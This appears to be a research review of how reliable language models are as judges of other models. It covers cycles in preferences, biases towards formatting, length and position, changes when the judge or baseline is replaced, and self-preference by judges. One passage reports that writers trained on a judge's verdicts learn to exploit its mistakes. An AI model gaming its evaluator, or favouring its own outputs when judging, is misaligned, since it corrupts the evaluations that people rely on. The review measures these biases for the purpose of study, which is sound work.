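A judge's preferences support a single ranking only if they don't form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare every pair of three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, in both orders, and counted how often the preferences formed a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo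 produced them on 21% to 23%, whatever the gap. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely better than chance. Both judges are now several generations old.

Counting cycles misses milder contradictions. Odds multiply in the Bradley–Terry model, so if A beats B with odds of 7 to 3, and B beats C with the same odds, A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 55% of the time hasn't produced a cycle, but its preferences still don't fit one scale. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between observed and implied preferences was about twice as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for GPT-4 Turbo.

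Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all the instructions removed all cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still changed with the choice of baseline system. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. Rewording the judge's instructions helped less. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier attempts with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

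Transitivity is no proof of good judgement either. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will never produce a cycle.

### Debiasing, and whether a bigger judge is a stronger one

*Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The most successful combined an order swap with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, agreed with human labels on 71.0% of 400 MT-Bench pairs. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the frontier models in the study, reached 69.5% at about fifteen times the cost. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, so Flash did about as well as Sonnet, but not clearly better.

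The method added 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, so how an evaluator used the judge mattered more than which of these two models it chose. Some of the gain may come from ties, because the method counts a reversal as a tie and the human labels also include ties. A judge that declares more ties could match more labels without getting better at identifying the better answer.

Swapping the order of the responses does not remove a judge's preference for formatting, which can be large. *Judging the Judges* also gave each judge pairs with the same content in two formats, plain prose and Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The bias score was the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred Markdown 57% of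 the time, while those four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o's score was only 0.10, so a preference for formatting may have distorted Liu and colleagues' results less than it would have with another oracle.

The same study found position bias of 0.04 or less for all five judges, which seems to conflict with the 12.5 points Norman and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference probably comes from how the bias was tested. *Judging the Judges* used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, and a judge can easily call two identical answers a tie. Position is more likely to affect its choice when the answers differ but neither is obviously better.

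Evaluators can also warn a judge about a particular bias, or have it check its first verdict for bias and then decide again. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests both approaches on Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models. For position bias, the paper measures only whether the verdict stays the same when the outputs are swapped, not whether the verdict is correct.

Other comparisons show that size is an unreliable guide to judging ability across model series. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), a test of 26 judges on programming tasks, small models that reason before answering, such as Qwen 3 8B, could beat non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. All 26 judges were sensitive to superficial changes, such as reordering the answers, renaming variables or adding misleading comments to the code.

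Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimated how sharply each judge distinguishes between models, without using any correct answers. They added a factor γ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here s is a model's estimated quality. If two models differ by one unit, a judge with γ = 0 chooses between them at random, and a judge with a higher γ favours the better model more often. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a γ of 0.046, so it would pick the better model about 51% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, a tenth of the size, had a γ of 1.419 (81%), and Kimi K2 Thinking had 3.511 (97%). But "better" here means ranked higher by the judges' own verdicts, so γ doesn't measure correctness. If most of the judges favoured Markdown, a judge with a stronger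 preference for it could get a higher γ.

Within one series, larger models usually judge better. From largest to smallest, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 scored 95.6%, 92.0% and 83.1% on JudgeBench. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) found a steeper drop among smaller models. In the Clef series, agreement with the reference judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 0.45 at 27 billion parameters to 0.18 at 9 billion. Classification performance fell less.

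Evaluators' choices in 2026 vary just as much. The contact-centre study, from November, used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its reference judges. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge GPT-5.4's legal reasoning. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade frontier models. Two other small judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, gave the same ranking on all 615 questions combined. This agreement is encouraging, but the ranking contained only three models, which can be placed in only six orders.

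### Strong for which task, and for which models?

A judge's strength on one task doesn't carry over reliably to another. In Tiwari's study, Llama 3 8B had a correlation of 0.592 with human scores on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics, while Qwen 2.5 7B had 0.506 on mathematics but 0.132 on writing. A model that does well at a related task may also be a weaker judge. In the contact-centre study, Qwen 3.8 27B was the best classifier, but its agreement with the reference judges was 0.52, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

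Some tasks are hard for every judge. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 workflows in which an AI agent must call several software tools, with later steps depending on earlier ones. On the hardest requests, without a correct solution to consult, all the judges scored between 77% and 82% accuracy, regardless of size. Detailed scoring criteria raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points, but showing a judge a correct solution sometimes lowered it.

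A judge's strength also depends on how its verdicts are used. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of short stories to reason before deciding and others to answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. But when the researchers used the judges' preferences to train new writers, the judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched settings. During training, a writer can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which a fixed test doesn't capture. However, this result has its own circularity, because the final ratings came from a larger model of the same family that the researchers had also trained to answer immediately. It may have shared the preferences of the judges that came out ahead. A smaller follow-up with a different judge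 was inconclusive.

An oracle can be strong for one group of generators and weak for another. Telling a good answer from a poor one is easier than choosing between two sophisticated answers when one contains a subtle error. *JudgeBench* starts from the premise that better models need better judges. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for ranking fifteen models from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B. It would be a doubtful oracle for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both identify the correct answer on JudgeBench far more often than it does.

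## How does the choice of oracle change the measured correlation?

With GPT-4o as the oracle, the generation-evaluation correlation on Arena-Hard was 0.971. Liu and colleagues then used each of their fifteen models in turn as the oracle, reusing verdicts they had already collected. Larger, more capable oracles generally produced higher correlations. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 70B gave a correlation of about 0.9, while small models such as Llama 3 8B gave much lower ones. Nearly all of the fifteen produced lower correlations than GPT-4o did. Correlations were again mostly higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval.

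Liu and colleagues left each oracle out of its own rankings, because it would always come first as a judge, however badly it wrote. Suppose a weak oracle ranks itself thirteenth of fifteen as a writer, while the other fourteen models hold the same order in both rankings. Including the oracle would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.72. Including an oracle that ranked itself first as a writer would not lower the correlation at all, so keeping the oracles in would have exaggerated the difference between strong and weak ones.

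Each oracle is excluded from the models it ranks, so each ranks a slightly different set of fourteen, which could itself make the results differ. The leave-one-out check with GPT-4o as the oracle suggests that this matters little, because the correlation calculated from the published win rates and kappas stays between 0.96 and 0.98 whichever model is left out. The missing model therefore can't explain the much lower correlations for small oracles, unless their rankings are far more sensitive to leaving out a model than GPT-4o's.

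### Noise lowers the correlation

Random error in the oracle's verdicts is the simplest explanation for the pattern. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct a correlation for measurement error. Applied here, Spearman's attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the win rates × reliability of the kappas)

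The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than error. Random errors spread out both sets of scores without making them vary together more, so the correlation falls. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.95, the observed correlation is 0.86 when both reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.48 when both are 0.5. An oracle that chooses at random has reliabilities of zero, so the expected correlation is also zero. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations.

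Unreliable ratings can greatly reduce the measured correlation. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares model judges with workers' ratings of AI in different occupations, and estimates the reliability of the average rating per occupation at only 0.093. If the attenuation formula's assumptions hold, even an error-free measure could correlate with those averages at no more than about √0.093, or 0.30.

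Testing each model on more prompts would reduce this loss, because each win rate would then average over more verdicts. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that increasing the number of observations does not reduce the loss, so testing more models wouldn't help.

A rough calculation shows how noisy the oracle can be before the correlation drops much. With GPT-4o as the oracle, the fifteen win rates on Arena-Hard have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Random error in a win rate based on 500 prompts is at most about 2.2 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.98. If another oracle copied GPT-4o's verdict on some share of the prompts and tossed a coin on the rest, the real gaps between models would be multiplied by that share, but the random error would stay about the same.

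| Verdicts copied from GPT-4o | Standard deviation of real win rates | Reliability of win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 points | 0.98 |
| 55% | 8 points | 0.92 |
| 20% | 3 points | 0.62 |
| 6% | 0.8 points | 0.13 |

Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.55 with GPT-4o, and Llama 3 8B had 0.06, which correspond to the 55% and 6% rows. On this estimate, noise in the win rates would lower a correlation of 0.97 to about 0.93 with Llama 3 70B as the oracle and about 0.35 with Llama 3 8B. The 70B figure is close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues report. Noise in the kappas would lower both estimates further, though probably not by much for Llama 3 70B, because each kappa averages over thousands of pairs.

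Reliability also depends on which models are in the test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a reliability coefficient as a property of the judge, because it partly reflects the answers the judge scored. If the real win rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, reliability with GPT-4o as the oracle would be about 0.64 instead of 0.98. This drop in reliability is one reason correlations shrink when models are close in quality.

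### A consistent bias can leave it high

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. That is doubtful here, because the same oracle's verdicts determine both the win rates and the answer key. If a consistent bias counts as error, the errors may be closely related, and the formula gains another term:

observed = true × √(r₁r₂) + error correlation × √((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

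Here r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. With both at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.95 contributes 0.475 to the observed correlation. If the errors correlate at 0.9, they add another 0.45, for a total of 0.925. An oracle with half the variance in its verdicts due to error could therefore appear almost as good as GPT-4o.

An extreme case is an oracle that always prefers the longer answer. It never reverses its preference after an order swap, so the consistency filter removes nothing. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it writes more than the baseline system, and its kappa depends only on how often it votes for the longer answer. In this invented example, careful readers have also ranked the five models by quality:

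| Model | Answers longer than the baseline's (win rate) | Votes for the longer answer | Kappa | Readers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 0.7 | 4 |
| B | 75% | 80% | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 55% | 65% | 0.3 | 5 |
| D | 40% | 70% | 0.4 | 1 |
| E | 20% | 55% | 0.1 | 3 |

The generation-evaluation correlation is 0.9, since only C and D swap places between the win-rate and kappa rankings. But the win-rate ranking has a correlation of −0.3 with the readers' ranking. The 0.9 shows only that models which write long answers also tend to vote for them. Without that tendency, the same biased oracle would produce a low correlation. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that an oracle is reliable, because a biased oracle can produce one too.

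Real judges are less extreme, but length can still affect their rankings. In Ayyagari's tests on AlpacaEval, all three judges with complete results ranked Qwen3 235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. After adjustments for length, the winner depended on the judge and the method of adjustment. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites calibration labels that a length-only rule reproduces better than the judge does, but it also cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no bias towards length.

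Weak judges seem to be more vulnerable to length bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges with answers that contained innocuous padding. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, but about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

### Replacing the judge

The fifteen-oracle experiment compares two rankings from the same oracle. Several studies from 2026 instead look at how much the ranking of writers changes when the judge changes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, in both orders. A user had already voted on each contest, so Han and Kim could compare each judge's ranking with the voters' ranking.

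| Judge | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in the opposite order, of 36 | Consistent after an order swap | Same result in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% | 80.7% |

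Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge when the order of the responses was swapped, but the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite came closer to the Arena voters' ranking. Han and Kim caution that this makes them closer to Arena users' preferences, not necessarily more correct.

GPT-6 Luna gave the same result in all three runs about 81% of the time, but its ranking barely resembled the voters' ranking. Voters had a statistically significant preference in 23 pairs of models. Luna also had a significant preference in 14 of these, but in seven of those it chose the model that voters had rejected. Random error would rarely produce so many such reversals, so Luna probably had a consistent bias, which collecting more verdicts wouldn't remove. However, Han and Kim found that random error could have produced any of the five tau values, so the rankings of only nine models aren't enough to distinguish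 bias from noise.

The judge's effect also varies by benchmark. Ayyagari had judges rank ten models, and the rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Kendall's tau of 0.96 on AlpacaEval but only 0.64 on Arena-Hard. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the Arena-Hard figure to 0.42, meaning the two judges ordered about 13 of the 45 model pairs differently. Part of this disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off some Arena-Hard answers, since judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers.

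Other rankings change less when the judge changes. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI, replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of 11 models, which changed the models' scores more than their order in the main ranking. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared single judges' rankings with the combined ranking from all its judges on a benchmark called MindEval. Only Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest judge, put a different model first.

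A newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, on four datasets. In 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, the only reliable gains were from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on two of the datasets. The tendency for larger oracles to give higher correlations may therefore mostly reflect how poor the smallest ones are.

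Even a new version of the same judge can rank items differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the top 30% of machine-learning research proposals as scored by old and new versions of three judges. The new version changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral.

If a new version of the judge is only more lenient, all scores rise together and a rank correlation stays the same. If it weighs the criteria differently, some proposals change rank, and rescaling the old scores cannot reproduce the new order. The new Mistral version failed differently, giving 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each one. A ranking of models should be more stable than a ranking of proposals, because each model's win rate averages hundreds of verdicts.

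When several judges are available, a statistical model can give the noisy ones less weight. Xu and colleagues do this with their factor γ, which measures how sharply a judge distinguishes between models, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses a similar factor. When ten judges ranked Chatbot Arena models, weighting the judges equally put GPT-4 third, behind two Claude models. Judge-aware weights put it first and raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996.

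Xu and colleagues also tried a pool of six weaker and two stronger judges, where weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That result overstates the gain, because the reference ranking came from the same weighted model fitted to all the data. The weights also can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Replacing the baseline system

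The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured both effects using Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. When five judges compared every pair of models, without a baseline, tau ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of 0.181. With the judge fixed, the difference in tau between the best and worst baselines was 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. For GPT-OSS 20B, tau was 0.505 with the best baseline and 0.200 with the worst.

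The effect isn't always this large. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeated its evaluation with Claude Opus 4.1 as the baseline. The win rates changed, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

In the fifteen-oracle experiment, the baseline on each benchmark was the same for every oracle. If an oracle preferred GPT-4's answers to nearly all the others, its correlation could be low for that reason alone. Repeating the experiment with several baselines would show how much of the difference between oracles depends on the choice of baseline.

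## When a judge prefers its own answers, is that bias or better quality?

AlpacaEval 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both its baseline and its default judge, so the judge compared every other model's answers with its own. If GPT-4 Turbo rated its own answers too generously, every other model's win rate would be too low. But GPT-4 Turbo was one of the strongest models at the time, and even a fair judge would have preferred its answers to those of most other models. The rate at which a judge chooses its own answers therefore isn't enough to show bias.

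Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants, so any test for it needs a separate estimate of quality. An example in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a test without one can mislead. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged the same pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them only 50.0%, which looks like self-preference by Qwen. But a panel of three other models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen had rated its own answers slightly too low.

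### Can a model recognise its own writing?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models could recognise their own news summaries. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models could to some extent tell their own text from text by people and other models, and fine-tuning made them very good at it. Models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly, which suggested that judges favour some answers because they recognise them.

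Later studies differ on how well models can recognize their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also cites a 2024 experiment that used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because the models picked whichever answer seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most were right less than 90% of the time, a score a model could reach by always answering no, since there were ten possible authors. When asked to name the author, they did little better than chance.

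A model may still react to its own text without being able to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured models' uncertainty about their next words and found that it was lower after they read their own text than after they read another model's, even when every model was told to write like a pirate.

Mahbub and Feng directly tested the link between self-recognition and bias in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, and asked the judge in a separate prompt which answer it had written. Recognition and preference correlated at 0.63 over more than 6,600 judgements. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a judge that assumes the better-looking answer is its own would produce the same correlation. The 2024 experiment found very similar behaviour in models.

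### Judging answers that can be checked

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and programming exercises, all of which have known answers. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders. Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

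To find out how much of this was deserved, Chen, Wei and colleagues took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures:

justified share = own answer chosen and correct / own answer chosen

harmful rate = own answer chosen but wrong / own answer wrong

The two figures have different denominators, so a judge can score high on both. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 900 of 1,000 such pairs. It chooses its own answer in 855 of those 900, and in 80 of the 100 where the other answer is correct. Its justified share is 855/935, or 91%, but its harmful rate is 80%. A judge that always chose its own answer would have a justified share of 90%. A high justified share therefore partly reflects how often the model is right, rather than how fairly it judges.

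Both figures rose with model strength. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to choose those answers over correct ones. Qwen 2.5 72B had a justified share of 96.6% and a harmful rate of 86% on the maths problems, and a harmful rate of 73% on MMLU. The link between strength and the harmful rate was weaker on programming.

The harmful rate also has a weakness, because it can count a judge's ordinary mistakes as self-preference. If a model miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112, it may well accept 112 when it acts as judge, whether the answer is its own or another model's.

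### Comparing the judge's errors with other models' errors

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to remove such mistakes. They start with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. For each one, they find another model whose answer was also worse than that reference, and have the judge compare each inferior answer with the reference:

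excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's inferior answer)

Suppose the correct answer is 102, and the judge prefers a wrong answer of 112 60% of the time when it wrote that answer itself and 55% of the time when another model did. The harmful rate would be 60%, but that is only 5 percentage points higher than when another model wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery, Mahbub, Chen and Wei, and Chen and Wang, totaling 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows a selection of the results.

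| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

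The 89.6% makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is for some judges. It is the unweighted average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and task. Sixteen exceed 100% because the judge was more likely to choose other models' inferior answers than its own, and these cases offset those with a clear bias. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Some large models still have an excess of around 20 points, although the maths figure for Qwen 2.5 72B comes from only 20 wrong answers.

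The negative result for GPT-4 comes from a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment. The comparison may be unfair, although it seems to overturn the original finding, because the other models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4. When two summaries are both worse than a reference, one can still be better than the other, so GPT-4 may have preferred the better one. GPT-5 supplied the quality labels, so the result also depends on that model's preferences.

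This problem is smaller when answers are either right or wrong. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately with only models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main analysis, but noisier.

### Open-ended answers

For open-ended answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard of quality. They took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate the panel gave them. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen 2.5 0.5B gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, while for the 14-billion-parameter version the gap was only 2.1 points.

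The panel is a fairly rough standard. It agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 sampled pairs (a kappa of about 0.43). All of those pairs came from the same two Llama models, so the check provides little evidence about other generators. But the measured bias did change with style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively style, the gap for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

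Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal answers from other models, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own in both orders of presentation.

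Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline.

These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so many pairs labeled equal may not have been. The baseline also does less than Yang, Hu and colleagues intended. It measures how often the judge, comparing answers by two other models, chooses a designated answer in both orders. But their definition counts every pair twice, with each answer designated once, so the baseline equals half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, regardless of which answers it prefers. If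 a judge prefers long answers and writes the longest ones, it will choose its own more often while the baseline stays the same, and the difference will look like self-preference.

A better way to separate self-preference from general taste is to compare how other judges rate the same answers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this with existing data in which five models judged model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films against human-written ones. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin then adjusted for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked model-written text, and found that judges chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference chance could easily produce. An effect of 5 points would probably have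 shown up in the data, but one of 3 points or less probably would not.

The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question is relevant to that business. Żatuchin also cites an experiment by Guey and Bougault, who used a program to check whether answers followed instructions. They found no self-preference in models from four families, but their test could have missed effects of up to 13 points.

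Newer models gave a very different result in Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. All eight then ranked the full set of eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The main measure compares two ranks for the same answer:

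rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own author

A positive value means a judge ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges had positive values, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average barely changed when the judges had no scoring criteria (1.26 places, on 100 questions). In 200 simulated patient consultations, it was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

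This measure corrects for the problem with raw win rates. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, a win rate that understates its self-preference because the other judges placed its answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also tended to rank it near the top, so the win rate alone would exaggerate its bias.

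The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. A judge that moves its own answer up must move other answers down, so when all eight judges do this, each answer's average rank from the other judges gets worse. On average, this effect accounts for an eighth of the 1.22 places, leaving about 1.07. Individual judges' bias scores aren't directly comparable either. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its rank bias of 0.97 was almost the highest it could get, while GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to move up.

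Physicians had not yet finished checking the rankings, so the study can't show which judges were right. If GPT-5.6 Sol correctly spots a strength in its own answers that the other judges miss, the measure counts this as bias. A judge may also be repeating its own mistake, as with the 112 in the maths example. Ansari and colleagues compare different judges on the same answer, so they can't separate such mistakes from self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues keep the same judge and vary who wrote the answer, which removes many of these mistakes. This difference probably explains part of why Roytburg and colleagues find that the bias mostly disappears, while Ansari and colleagues find it in every judge.

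### Does hiding the author's name help?

Ansari and colleagues also repeated the rankings for 200 questions, this time naming each answer's author. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places with the names hidden to 1.15 with them shown. The judges were therefore probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style, format or medical content.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found nearly the opposite. To remove the effect of style, they had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the selections out of seven. When no label said whose selection it was, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting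 for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, they found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. Including those two raised the average to 0.18, although a further analysis that let the effect vary by judge found no significant bias.

Judges gave a selection 0.43 points more when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", and it made no difference whether the label was true. In a follow-up with full research proposals, the same labels raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores.

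The wording of the labels may explain why the two studies disagree. Chae and colleagues told the judge which work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues gave a model's name, which a judge may not connect with itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji's *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they currently took themselves to be. A list of story elements also gives a judge much less information than a full medical answer, so a label may influence its judgement more. Hiding authorship is still a sensible precaution, especially when a model revises its own drafts and the prompt would normally identify them as its own. But a judge can still favour its own style or repeat its own mistakes.

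### Are more capable judges fairer?

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that bias falls as models get larger, while Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the harmful rate rises. Roytburg and colleagues' reanalysis helps reconcile these findings because it used the same AlpacaEval answers and panel verdicts as Chen, Wang and colleagues. The table shows Qwen 2.5 judges comparing their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B.

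| Size of Qwen 2.5 judge | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. Random choice gives a model's own answers a win rate of about 50%, so if they should win only 8% of the time, the model will appear to overrate them by 42 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured almost the same gap for this model, 41.7 points, yet it was no more likely to choose an inferior answer when that answer was its own. Larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own answers.

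The 14B model's small gap of 2.1 points can also hide errors in both directions. Suppose a judge deserves to win half its comparisons. If it chooses its own answer in 25% of the comparisons it should lose and rejects it in 21% of those it should win, its win rate is only 2 points too high. The two kinds of error largely cancel out in the average, but the individual verdicts are still wrong.

More capable judges are therefore usually more accurate, but they aren't reliably less biased towards their own answers. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the excess on MMLU also rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. This pattern doesn't hold consistently in other series or in newer models. Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its measured bias. Of the 13 models that could reliably tell good answers from much worse ones, six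 clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' and three were roughly neutral. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias but was only fourth by average rank as a writer.

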